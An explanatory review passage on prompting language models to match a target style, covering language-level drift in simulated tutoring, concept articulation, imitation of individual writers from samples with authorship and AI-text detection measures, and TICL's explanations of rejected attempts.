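One of their measures was the Fernández Huerta score, a Spanish readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. Higher scores mean easier text. Averaged over all nine turns, the levels came out in the intended order for every model:

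| Tutor model | A1 | B1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.3 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 |

The instruction clearly had an effect, but the tutor told to write at the advanced level, C1, still produced fairly simple text. Its score was in the eighties, which on a common reading of the scale suits Spanish children of ten or eleven. The formula may not work well on short chat messages, and children's reading ages are a poor guide to the level of adults learning a second language. Even so, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan doubt that the models reached C1.

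As the conversations went on, the tutor's messages also became gradually harder to read at every level, and the gaps between A1, B1 and C1 narrowed. Messages grew longer at every level too, and the differences in length between levels shrank. Gemma was a partial exception, because its B1 messages suddenly became easier near the end. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this convergence "alignment drift". It is worst for beginners, whose tutor starts out simple and becomes steadily more difficult.

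The model received the full system prompt at every turn, but the amount of other text around it grew. Nine A1 messages from Llama totaled about 1,000 words on average, several times the length of the system prompt, and the student's replies added more. Earlier messages may act as examples of the style to follow, so one sentence from the tutor that is slightly too hard would make another more likely.

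The simulated student may have caused part of the drift. Its system prompt, which was identical for all three tutors, described it as learning Spanish but gave no level. If the student writes similarly to an A1 tutor and a C1 tutor, it will push both towards the same style. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge the problem but expect similar results with human students, because other researchers have seen models drift from their system prompts in conversations with real users. But a real beginner writes short, simple sentences, which might help keep the tutor at A1.

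Some of the change may also come from the subject matter. A conversation that opens with "Hola" moves from greetings, which are easy to read at any level, to topics that need longer words. That could explain why all the messages became harder, but it explains less well why the levels converged.

With these models, the effect of an instruction given at the start of a conversation weakened noticeably within nine turns but never disappeared. Repeating the level before each reply is an obvious and easy remedy, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also had no tutor that received only the level name, so it cannot show whether the description made the instruction last longer. Larger models may keep to a level better than these did.

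### Which qualities a definition can convey

Language levels lend themselves to definition because much of a level comes down to vocabulary and sentence length. Many styles depend on qualities that are harder to put into words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested about 1,200 concepts from eight domains to find out which ones language models can convey to each other. Their test works like a guessing game:

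1. A model receives a prompt that states a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
2. Another model sees the texts and the labels but not the prompt. It works out what the labels have in common and writes its own prompt for the concept.
3. The model that did the labelling then labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the reconstructed one.

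If the two sets of labels match, putting the concept into words has preserved its meaning. Spangher and colleagues measure the match as mutual information, which is how much one set of labels tells you about the other. It is 0 bits when the sets are unrelated and at most 1 bit for yes-or-no labels. In one check on 55 criteria, it was only 0.052 bits. If half the texts have the label, that corresponds to agreement on about 63% of texts, compared with 50% by chance.

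Spangher and colleagues also searched for the best possible prompt for each concept. They collected short fragments, such as "no filler words" for concise wording, and kept the ones that improved the labelling. They then repeated the test with models of different sizes to estimate whether a prompt could convey the concept to much more capable models.

Models can already handle concepts that depend on a small part of the text, such as a surprise at the end of a joke. Stronger models may also handle qualities of a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent. Spangher and colleagues predict that progress will level off for the remaining concepts, such as "comic voice", which tend to involve identity and awareness of social groups. People had moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with, so vagueness is not the main problem.

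Definitions and explanations helped most with the concepts that could be conveyed to the model. For the rest, Spangher and colleagues expected examples to convey what a definition leaves out, but they found only limited evidence of this. In their abstract, they claim more strongly that such concepts cannot be transmitted even with examples. In their introduction, they write only that they are unable to conclude that examples help, which fits the limited evidence better.

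All of this concerns labelling texts, which is easier than writing them. A model might learn to recognize a comic voice without being able to produce one, or write in a style that it cannot describe. A good match also shows only that the labels followed some rule that words can express. If a model labelled every long text as coherent, another model could discover the rule "longer than average" and reproduce the labels perfectly, although neither would have assessed coherence. Spangher and colleagues recognize this weakness and, as a check, tested their method on labels made with known rules.

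### When a definition adds information

The errors that Malik and colleagues measured roughly separate what a model already associates with a level's name from what it gets from the description. Adding the name to a prompt that mentioned no level removed 84% of GPT-4's error, 57% of Mistral-7B's and 15% of Llama-2-7B's. Adding the description then lowered the error by a further 0.18 points for GPT-4, 0.48 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for Llama-2-7B, so the description contributed more when the name had helped less.

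By this reasoning, a definition should matter most when a term is rare or has a special meaning for the person using it. For example, if a company's "friendly" style means using first names and never apologizing more than once, even a very capable model can't infer those rules from the word alone.

Before writing a definition, one could ask the model for its own to check whether it already knows the term, but a model that answers correctly may still not apply the definition. Malik and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could already describe each CEFR level accurately, yet its error fell by about a third when they put a description in the prompt. The description may have led the model to use its existing knowledge more consistently, or the gain may have come from the description's word-frequency ranges, which the official definitions do not contain.

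Those ranges also suggest that a useful definition describes something a writer can act on and a reader can check, such as "the 1,000 most frequent words". "Very simple sentences" leaves the model to decide what counts as simple. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) goes much further by turning the levels into numerical rules. It starts with 44 measurable features of expert-graded texts and keeps the six that best separate the levels, including average word length, vocabulary variety and the share of pronouns. The rules guide fine-tuning instead of going into a prompt, so they do not show whether a model could follow such a definition from the prompt alone.

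## Demonstrations: imitating 400 everyday writers from five samples

Few people could define their own writing style well enough for a prompt. They can provide samples of their writing instead, and a model may pick up habits from these that the writer has never noticed. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models imitate 400 ordinary writers from samples. Five samples improved the imitation for every kind of text tested, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

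### The writers and the prompts

The texts came from four public collections:

| Collection | Writers | Test texts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails by employees of the energy company Enron | 150 | 3,884 | 309 |
| Reuters news articles | 50 | 2,500 | 584 |
| Posts on the forum site Reddit | 100 | 8,451 | 333 |
| Personal blogs | 100 | 25,224 | 319 |

Wang and colleagues split each writer's texts in half. One half supplied the samples and the training data for the scoring programs, and the other half supplied the test texts. They then took each test text through three steps:

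1. GPT-4.1 summarized the text, so that the prompt could say what the new text should be about.
2. A model received the summary, the genre, the approximate length and five texts picked at random from the writer's other half. The prompt told the model to analyse the writer's style and to make the new text indistinguishable from the writer's own work.
3. Scoring programs compared the new text with the writer's real texts.

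The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each wrote about 40,000 texts. The OpenAI and Google models also wrote every text from the summary alone, as a zero-shot baseline. The researchers left out fine-tuning, because it costs too much to repeat for every user, and methods that add explanations to the samples, because these need repeated calls to the model.

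### Four automatic measures

Authorship attribution means choosing the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on real texts from each collection and counted an imitation as a success if the target writer was among the classifier's top five guesses. Random guessing would succeed 3% of the time for emails, 5% for forum posts and blogs, and 10% for news.

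Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Here a classifier compared each imitation with the real text that its summary was based on. Unlike attribution, verification can reject an imitation. Attribution always returns five names, so a clumsy imitation can pass just because it resembles most other candidates' writing even less.

The stylometric distance shows how far a text departs from a writer's usual habits. The researchers counted features such as categories of words and patterns of syntax, and combined them with a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

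**distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))**

In this formula, x lists the features of the new text, μ lists the writer's averages, and Σ records how much each feature varies across the writer's texts and which features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. If a writer's texts average 12 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 2, a new text with 18 words per sentence is at a distance of 3. For a writer with the same average but a standard deviation of 6, the distance is only 1. With several features, Σ also keeps the formula from double-counting features that vary together, such as sentence length and number of commas.

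The last measure is GPTZero, a commercial program that classifies texts as human- or machine-written. It can show whether an imitation passes as human writing, but not whether it resembles the target writer's style.

Wang and colleagues did not have a large group of people rate the imitations. A coworker reading an email may be easier to satisfy than a classifier, or may notice something that none of the programs measures.

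### Attribution improved most for emails

The table shows how often the classifiers placed the target writer among their top five guesses when given GPT-4o's texts. The share of the gap closed is measured against real texts by the same writers.

| Genre | Zero-shot | With five samples | Real texts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% | 61% |
| Blogs | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% | 28% |
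| News | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 25% |
| Forum posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% | 12% |

The news scores are misleading because journalists tend to cover distinct topics, so a summary of an article often reveals which reporter wrote it. The four models with a baseline scored 84% to 88% on news without seeing any of the writer's work. That leaves only 7 to 11 points between the zero-shot score and the score for real articles, and small differences within that range produce shares from 17% for GPT-4o mini to 81% for Gemma 3 27B. The shares for the other genres vary much less between models, from 55% to 67% for emails, 27% to 33% for blogs and 10% to 23% for forum posts.

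Topic helps in the other genres too, since 28.6% for emails is far above the 3% of random guessing. Both prompts contain the same summary, so subtracting the zero-shot score removes most of this effect. But the five sample emails may contain the sender's name, usual sign-off and colleagues' names. If the model copies these, a classifier trained on that sender's emails may recognize them. Wang and colleagues say they excluded several kinds of email, such as automated and forwarded ones, but do not mention removing signatures or greetings. Some of the 61% may therefore reflect copied details.

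### Verification shows how far the blogs fell short

These are the verification results for GPT-4o. The first two columns of figures show how often the classifiers judged its text and the real text to have the same author.

| Genre | Zero-shot | With five samples | Accuracy on pairs of real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 85.0% | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| News | 93.1% | 95.3% | 89.2% |
| Forum posts | 56.7% | 63.7% | 87.7% |
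| Blogs | 8.2% | 19.4% | 91.4% |

The last column measures something different from GPT-4o's figures, so the higher score for GPT-4o's emails doesn't show that they do better than real ones. GPT-4o's figures count only pairs that should get the answer "same". The last column gives accuracy on real pairs, only four in ten of which had the same author, so it also counts different-author pairs that the classifiers correctly rejected. A classifier that always answered "different" would score 60% on those real pairs.

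Taken at face value, the blog scores mean that the samples closed 13% of the gap. That figure is rough, because the classifiers got 8.6% of the real blog pairs wrong. If all of those mistakes were same-author pairs, the classifiers recognized 78.5% of such pairs, and measured against that rate the samples closed 16% of the gap. If none were, the classifiers recognized 100%, and the share falls to 12%, so it is small in either case.

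With zero-shot prompts, which included no samples of the writer's work, the classifiers still accepted 85% of emails and 93% of news articles as the writer's own. They probably responded to shared content, since the model wrote each text from a summary of the real one it was compared with. High verification scores for emails and news are therefore weak evidence of a style match. The blogs are the most informative genre here because only their classifiers rejected most of the zero-shot texts.

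### Closer to the writer but still recognizably machine-written

Samples also reduced the stylometric distance to the target writer in every genre, although real texts remained closest. In the follow-up tests, which used fewer texts and three of the models, 82.7% of the blog imitations were closer to the target writer's averages than to other writers'. The same was true of 81.9% of real blog posts in the main test, so the imitations did about as well as real posts on this measure.

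This result and the verification result can both be true, because an imitation can be unlike anything the blogger would write and still resemble that blogger's writing more than the writing of the other 99.

GPTZero classed at least 99% of the real texts in each genre as human, but fewer than 5% of the zero-shot texts from any model. When the prompt included writing samples, 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails passed as human, as did about a fifth of its texts in each other genre. For GPT-4o, the rates were 17% for emails and below 1% for every other genre. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is better at detecting OpenAI's models, so this comparison doesn't show that Gemini writes more naturally. The increase within each model is more trustworthy, since the same detector was used with and without samples.

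The two prompts also gave different instructions. The zero-shot prompt asked for a text of a given genre and length and never mentioned imitation, while the prompt with samples asked for writing indistinguishable from the author's. Asking the model to write like an ordinary person might have fooled the detector more often even without samples. Giving the model five samples by a different writer would have been a good control for separating the effect of seeing any human writing from the effect of seeing the author's own.

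### More samples and better-chosen samples

In follow-up tests with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, Wang and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference on any of the four measures. They report these results only in charts. Most of the benefit must come from the first two samples or from the instruction to imitate. They did not test prompts with only one sample.

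They also tried choosing samples on the same topic as the target text or of similar length. In another version, they kept the five random samples and added the opening of the target text, up to 50 words or a fifth of the text, for the model to continue. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

| Genre and measure | Five random samples | Same topic | Similar length | Random samples and real opening |
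|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails: attribution | 69.3% | 36.0% | 71.4% | 60.5% |
| Emails: judged human | 36.8% | 39.7% | 23.7% | 46.5% |
| News: attribution | 89.7% | 81.1% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| News: judged human | 8.5% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.5% |
| Forum posts: attribution | 35.4% | 16.6% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Forum posts: judged human | 10.9% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 22.1% |
| Blogs: attribution | 43.9% | 22.1% | 43.0% | 38.7% |
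| Blogs: judged human | 9.0% | 8.6% | 27.5% | 21.7% |

Samples on the same topic as the requested text roughly halved attribution for emails, forum posts and blogs, compared with random samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples from one topic show too little of the writer's range. But the share of texts closest to their own writer's averages barely changed, falling from 72.1% to 70.0% for emails and staying at 82.7% for blogs. If the samples had conveyed less of the style, that share should have dropped more. Perhaps random samples raise attribution partly by supplying names and phrases from the writer's other subjects. If so, the attribution gains in the main test also overstate how much style the models learned.

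Samples of similar length raised verification slightly in every genre, but on forum posts they lowered the share of texts closest to their own writer's averages from 71.8% to 56.6%. They also made forum posts and blogs look more human to GPTZero, but made emails look less human.

Including the real opening raised the share of outputs judged human in every genre, by 7 to 13 points. Wang and colleagues call this the strongest boost to human-likeness, although samples of similar length raised the share more for forum posts and blogs. Attribution fell for emails and blogs with the opening. This may be because they scored only the continuation, which would leave out an email's greeting.

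The writer's consistency may matter too. In the product-review test described earlier, Gupta and Ishihara found that models imitated reviewers more closely when the reviewers' own texts were more alike. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and between 0.2 and 0.5 for most of the other models. This may be partly arithmetic, because any new text lies further on average from a scattered set of samples than from a tight one with the same centre. Having an unusual style made a reviewer neither easier nor harder to imitate.

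### Later tests on other models

Newer models have since replaced all six that Wang and colleagues tested. The closest repeat is by Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, who took 50 writers from the same collection of blogs. The model was Qwen 3 32B, which is publicly available and much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Sawant gave it neutral summaries of real posts and compared four prompts:

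- the summary alone
- the summary and five posts by the blogger
- the summary and a style profile that the model had written after reading up to ten posts, without the posts themselves
- the summary, posts by the blogger, posts by other people to avoid resembling, and measurements such as average sentence length

The main measure was LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognize texts by the same author. A higher score means greater similarity.

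| Texts compared with the blogger's posts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Qwen with five posts | 0.508 |
| Qwen with a written profile | 0.502 |
| Qwen with posts, contrasting posts and measurements | 0.494 |
| Qwen with the summary alone | 0.484 |

Showing the model five of a blogger's posts closed 9% of the gap between the zero-shot text and the blogger's own writing, which is close to the 12% to 16% from the verification of GPT-4o's blogs. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the gain may be due to chance.

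All of Qwen's texts were also less like the target blogger's than another blogger's posts were. The samples may still have had an effect, since Qwen's texts scored 0.497 on average against the right blogger and 0.459 against the wrong ones, a difference of 0.038, compared with 0.130 for real posts. But these averages include texts written from the summary alone, so topic may explain part of the difference. The low scores may also reflect format, since the prompts asked for two or three paragraphs and real posts can take any form.

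One blogger looked back at posts from a year earlier by listing links to them. Given only the summary, Qwen wrote a polished reflection on learning and personal growth. Given the profile as well, it opened with "Cheers!!!" and used a chattier tone, but still reflected on growth and change. It imitated the blogger's punctuation but not the blogger's structure, partly because the summary described the topic and left out the list.

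A smaller test with another model, GLM-4 32B, suggests that prompts can matter more than they did for Qwen. Its scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.576 depending on the prompt, all below the 0.626 for a stranger. Sawant does not say which prompt did best.

Gupta and Ishihara found much the same with more capable models from late 2025. On their LUAR-based distance, Claude Opus 4.5's imitations were 0.377 from the target reviewer's texts, about as far as a stranger's reviews (0.371). Those of the GPT-5.2 models, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were at least 0.43 away. Only Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were closer than a stranger's reviews, at 0.300, and it copied whole sentences. Gupta and Ishihara had no zero-shot baseline, so they couldn't measure how much the samples helped. None of these follow-ups includes a model released in 2026.

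*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) casts further doubt on the high verification scores for emails. It reports a test in which GPT-4o rewrote one person's text in another's style, using Enron emails, text messages and tweets. Six established verification methods mostly rejected the results as not by the target writer. The email imitations were the hardest to reject with confidence, but their acceptance rate was far below the 96% in the earlier test. Zeng and Nini point out that Wang and colleagues relied on their own verifier. Zeng and Nini also removed signatures and routine greetings from the emails and had GPT-4o rewrite someone else's text, so names and shared content could not easily cause a false match.

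### Adding a written description to the samples

A written description might help if the samples don't make clear which habits matter. Gupta and Ishihara compared a plain request with one that told the model to match sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy. The average distance changed by less than 0.02 for five of the six models and worsened from 0.447 to 0.532 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The instructions were the same for every reviewer, so they named kinds of habit but didn't describe any one reviewer's.

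Zeng and Nini tried more specific guidance. In one version, GPT-4o first read the samples and wrote its own checklist of the writer's habits. In another, it drafted several plans and texts and voted on the best. Neither was consistently better than a one-sentence request.

In Sawant's experiment, the profile replaced the samples. A model judge listed five typical traits from ten posts by each blogger, then checked the new texts for them. Texts written from the profile showed 54% of the traits, compared with 38% for those written from the summary alone. But the bloggers' own posts showed only 43%. A language model wrote both the profile and the checklist to describe the same writer, so the score mainly shows that Qwen followed the profile. Repeated readings of the same posts also produced largely different lists of traits.

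The judge was no more reliable at deciding whether the blogger could have written a text. It accepted 31% of the texts written with five sample posts and 30% of the blogger's real posts. When the prompt used the real post's first sentence instead of a neutral summary, the judge accepted 50% of the texts written with no other information about the blogger, so that one sentence affected the verdict more than five samples did.

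Sawant concludes that stronger instructions would not help, because the prompt with five posts already told Qwen to match the style as closely as possible. But *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, says that prompt had no explicit instruction and reports the same score of 0.508. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment can't show whether the instruction matters.

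The type of description may also matter. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) tested nine publicly available models on social media replies. Examples of a user's style made the replies modestly more realistic, but descriptions of the user's persona, from which a model can only guess how the user writes, did not. A classifier could still identify AI text with 70% to 80% accuracy.

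*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* reports a more encouraging result for concrete instructions. Kim and Jurgens trained a program to convert a numerical representation of a text's style into instructions such as "Use short, punchy words". Models that followed these instructions came 26% closer to the style of human-written texts than they did with baselines that gave a model the text itself. The program learned from 1.8 million generated texts whose style instructions were known, so an ordinary user can't reproduce the method by asking a chatbot to describe some samples. The measure of closeness may favour the method, because it compares style representations similar to those the program converts into instructions.

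### Writers repeat themselves more than models do

Imitations may stand out partly because people reuse favourite words and phrases. In Zeng and Nini's test, GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than the target writers' in all three collections. LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitated emails 69% more often than it rejected real emails by the wrong person, so it may have been detecting machine writing in general as well as the absence of one writer's habits.

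The product reviews show a similar pattern. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did, although the comparison exaggerates the difference. Gupta and Ishihara compared three real reviews with three others, but compared only one generated review with three real ones, so the generated text had fewer chances to match.

An instruction not to copy therefore helps prevent a model from passing off someone's sentences as new writing, but it may also discourage the stock phrases that make the writer recognizable. When the detailed prompt forbade copying, Grok's exact matches with the samples fell from 38 sentences to 2, and its imitations became less accurate. GPT-5.2 Pro's exact matches fell from 13 to 1, and its imitations improved slightly. The detailed prompt also added the style guidance, so the effect of the copying ban alone is unclear.

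## Explanations of good and bad attempts

Samples show a model how someone writes, but the model still has to infer which habits matter and where its own writing differs. An explanation can supply that information. Researchers first measured what explanations add on questions with a right answer, and later on personal style. Several groups, including Lampinen and colleagues, tested explanations in prompts around 2022, often on reasoning problems.

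### Explanations in reasoning problems

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four models, including text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Lu and colleagues later used. In two of the three tasks, the model answered questions about a short passage. For example, one passage included the facts that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the model had to name the person who hangs out with a student. The explanation consisted of those two facts. In the third task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

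Each prompt contained between 6 and 32 solved examples. In one version, the explanation in each example came before the answer, so the model also wrote an explanation before answering the new question. In another, the explanation came after the answer, so only the explanations in the examples could influence the model's answer. The table averages accuracy over the three tasks.

| Model | Examples only | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
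|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.7% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3 (original version) | 47.3% | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.9% | 54.8% | 52.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.9% | 75.9% | 81.6% |

Only text-davinci-002 clearly benefited, and it gained most when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the explanation came after the answer, its accuracy rose by 9 points on the puzzles and hardly changed on the other two tasks. A prompt for style is usually closer to the second case, because the model reads the explanations and then writes its text straight away. The larger gain from reasoning first may not carry over to style.

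The models' explanations were often false. On the puzzles, text-davinci-001 stated the facts correctly in 73% of cases when it explained before answering and in 52% when it explained after. The figures for text-davinci-002 were 92% and 83%. In another task, text-davinci-001 answered a question about one manga series with a number that the passage gave for a different series. Such errors matter for any method that relies on a model to explain its own mistakes.

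### How a model learns from its rejected attempts

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, built such a method for imitating an author's style. They call it TICL. The model practises on writing tasks that the author has already completed:

1. The prompt starts with several of these tasks and the author's text for each. One task is held back.
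2. The model writes its own text for the held-back task, trying to match the author's style.
3. The same model compares its attempt with the author's real text. It considers length, format, paragraph structure, sentence structure, punctuation, syntax, voice and diction. It then explains briefly what to change and decides whether the two styles match.
4. If they don't match, the attempt and the explanation join the prompt next to the author's text, labelled as stylistically inconsistent.
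5. The cycle repeats with another task and the longer prompt, for four passes through the author's texts. A model judge then helps to choose the version of the prompt that worked best on two further texts.

Here is an invented entry for an office manager who writes curt emails:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Write an email telling staff that the car park will be closed on Friday. |
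| Author's text | "Car park's shut Friday. They're resurfacing it, finally. Try the one behind the church." |
| Rejected attempt | "Dear all, please note that the car park will be closed on Friday for resurfacing. Additionally, we recommend the car park behind the church. Thank you for your cooperation." |
| Explanation | "Remove the greeting and the thanks. Replace 'please note that' and 'Additionally' with short, plain sentences. Use contractions and allow a dry aside such as 'finally'." |

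The model might infer from the author's text alone that this email is short because there is little to report. The rejected attempt shows what the model writes by default on the same subject. The explanation turns the difference between the two texts into advice that also applies to emails on other subjects, such as the Christmas party.

### How much TICL improved the imitations

Cho and colleagues worked with texts by 10 journalists and 10 students, who had written emails and essays on controversial topics. They used seven of each writer's 12 texts to build the prompt, two to choose the best version and three for the test. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4o also judged the results by reading five of the writer's texts and choosing which of two new texts was closer in style.

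In the main comparison, one of the two texts was the author's own. This table shows how often the judge chose the model's text instead:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude, students | Claude, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Author's texts as demonstrations | 21.0% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Demonstrations and a written style guide | 12.0% | 21.5% | 44.0% | 51.0% |
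| TICL | 31.0% | 28.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

A win rate of 50% means that the judge chose the imitation as often as the real text. When GPT-4o imitated students, demonstrations of the author's writing closed 39% of the gap to 50%, and TICL closed 60%. For journalists, the demonstrations closed 44% and TICL closed 50%. With Claude, the demonstrations closed 87% of the gap for students and raised the win rate for news articles above 50%. In all four cases, the demonstrations contributed more than everything TICL added to them.

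The highest win rate that Cho and colleagues report for TICL is 91.5%, for Claude's news articles. That comparison was with DITTO, an earlier method that fine-tunes a small model, Mistral 7B, for each author, and not with the author's own writing. Claude beat DITTO 86.5% of the time with plain demonstrations and 90.0% of the time with a style guide, and the latter is not significantly different from 91.5%. Averaged over both models and both groups of authors, TICL beat DITTO in 76.6% of comparisons and plain demonstrations did so in 69.9%. The 91.5% therefore mostly reflects the advantage of a stronger model with good samples.

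### Rejected attempts and explanations tested separately

To find out which part of TICL mattered, Cho and colleagues removed the parts in turn and repeated the comparison with the students' own texts.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 21.0% | 43.5% |
| With rejected attempts | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| With rejected attempts and explanations | 31.0% | 54.5% |

The rejected attempts added 2.5 points for each model. The explanations added a further 7.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Claude, about three quarters of the total gain.

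These differences are uncertain because each win rate comes from 300 comparisons that cover only 30 writing tasks. Even if all 300 were independent, the standard error of a difference between two win rates would be about 3.5 to 4 points. The gain from rejected attempts could easily be chance, while the gain from explanations is about twice the standard error for each model. The results for individual students make a real effect more likely. Compared with plain demonstrations, TICL raised GPT-4o's win rate for eight of the ten students and lowered it for none. It raised Claude's for seven and lowered it for one, from 40% to 15%.

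The size of the effect is also in doubt because some of the published figures disagree. Claude's TICL win rates for the ten students average 60.0%, but the main results list 54.5%. Three of TICL's other seven win rates in the main results are also lower than the averages of the individual authors' results. If the individual results are right, the benefit is larger than the main results show.

Cho and colleagues did not test explanations without the rejected attempts, or add an equal amount of unrelated text. Their style guide comes close to the first test. The model wrote it from the author's texts, covering the same eight features as the explanations, but without seeing any rejected attempts. The guide made GPT-4o's imitations worse and left Claude's about the same, so adding a description of the author's style evidently did not help by itself.

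Another test swapped parts of the prompts between the two models. GPT-4o did about as well with Claude's explanations (a 32.5% win rate) as with its own (31.0%), and Claude did about as well with GPT-4o's explanations (55.0%) as with its own (54.5%). But when GPT-4o received Claude's entire prompt, including Claude's rejected attempts, its win rate fell to 18.3%, below its result with plain demonstrations. Claude's fell to 42.5% with GPT-4o's entire prompt. It seems to matter little which model writes the explanations, as long as they address mistakes made by the model being prompted.

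### Why explanations did not help in mathematics

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, found nearly the reverse. They gave seven models eight solved mathematics problems in three versions: with correct answers only, with a wrong and a correct answer to each problem, and with both answers and an explanation of the mistake. On average, the models did best with both answers and no explanation. This prompt also worked better than one with additional correct examples.

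The size of the effect depended on the task. Llama 3 70B corrected 26.5% of wrong answers to competition problems without explanations and 21.8% with them. On new problems of the same kind, the figures were almost identical, at 48.4% and 48.1%. Both were higher than the 43.9% it reached with correct answers only.

A likely reason for the conflict is that a wrong calculation beside a correct one already reveals the mistake. If one solution divides by four and the other multiplies by four, a sentence pointing this out adds little. But two emails about a car park can differ in dozens of ways, and only some of the differences reflect the author's habits, so an explanation can add more by identifying which ones do.

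The source of the mistakes also differed. Alazraki and colleagues collected wrong answers from older or smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B, so the explanations may have described errors that the stronger models would not have made. TICL's explanations concern the model's own errors, and the exchange of prompts between GPT-4o and Claude suggests that this matters. Neither study tested the two reasons against each other.

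### The habits that TICL reduced

GPT-4o kept much of its formal default style even with the author's texts in the prompt. Cho and colleagues compared the phrases it used under different prompts. It used "additionally" and "therefore" significantly more often with plain demonstrations, and "so why" and "honestly" significantly more often with TICL.

One student argued that a school did not invade anyone's privacy by acting on a public post about a planned shooting. The student asked rhetorical questions and answered one with a plain "No." Given demonstrations, GPT-4o wrote "I hold the firm belief" and began a sentence with "Hence". With TICL, it wrote "It's simple", asked the reader a question and ended by thanking the reader for hearing it out. The TICL version is closer to the student's tone, although the student closed with a brief "Thanks for your time".

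The word counts compare plain demonstrations with the whole of TICL, so they do not show whether the explanations or the rejected attempts removed the formal phrases. The evidence for some of the differences is also weak. The result for "so why" only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and a search through thousands of phrases will find some that pass by chance. The result for "additionally" is stronger.

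### Whether the judge can be trusted

All of TICL's win rates depend on GPT-4o's ability to judge style. Cho and colleagues tested that ability on pairs of texts that students had written in response to the same prompt, one by the target author and one by someone else. GPT-4o identified the author's text in 89.5% of pairs. Three people who judged 100 such pairs were right 85.4% of the time.

Cho and colleagues treat this difference as a reason not to use human raters, but with only 100 pairs it could be due to chance. People also did better than GPT-4o when it saw three samples instead of five (82.6%). The test shows that people could have judged the students' imitations, but none did. Cho and colleagues also don't report scores from authorship classifiers like those of Wang and colleagues. They chose the 10 authors in each group whose texts GPT-4o recognized most reliably, so the results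 apply to people with a distinctive and consistent style.

Telling two students apart is easier than telling two machine-written texts apart. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, measured the difference with 636 sets of texts. In each set, a judge read one text and chose which of two others was closer to it in style. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the best of the seven model judges:

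| Texts to choose between | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Same author and genre, or a different author and genre | 96.1% |
| Same author, or a different author in the same genre | 80.7% |
| Machine text written with a sample of the author's work, or without one | 67.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. In the hardest test, BLEU, a simple formula that counts shared sequences of words, was right 63.1% of the time, and the difference from GPT-4.1 could be chance. But this test may be unfair to the judges, because it counts the text written with a sample as the correct choice even if the sample didn't change the style. Jangra and colleagues noticed that the machine texts often lacked the human writers' ellipses, unusual capitals and slang, which gave the judges fewer clues.

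Errors by the judge could explain TICL's gains only if the judge favoured TICL's texts for some reason other than their similarity to the author's. Random errors would push every win rate towards 50% and so make the prompts' results look more alike.

The judge probably doesn't prefer machine text in general, since it chose the student's real text in at least 97.5% of comparisons when the models wrote without samples. More surprisingly, it preferred Claude's imitations to the authors' own texts more than half the time. An unbiased judge could do this if an imitation followed an author's usual habits more closely than the author did. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* describes one author who departed from habit, a researcher whose earlier abstracts avoided personal pronouns but whose next one used "we propose".

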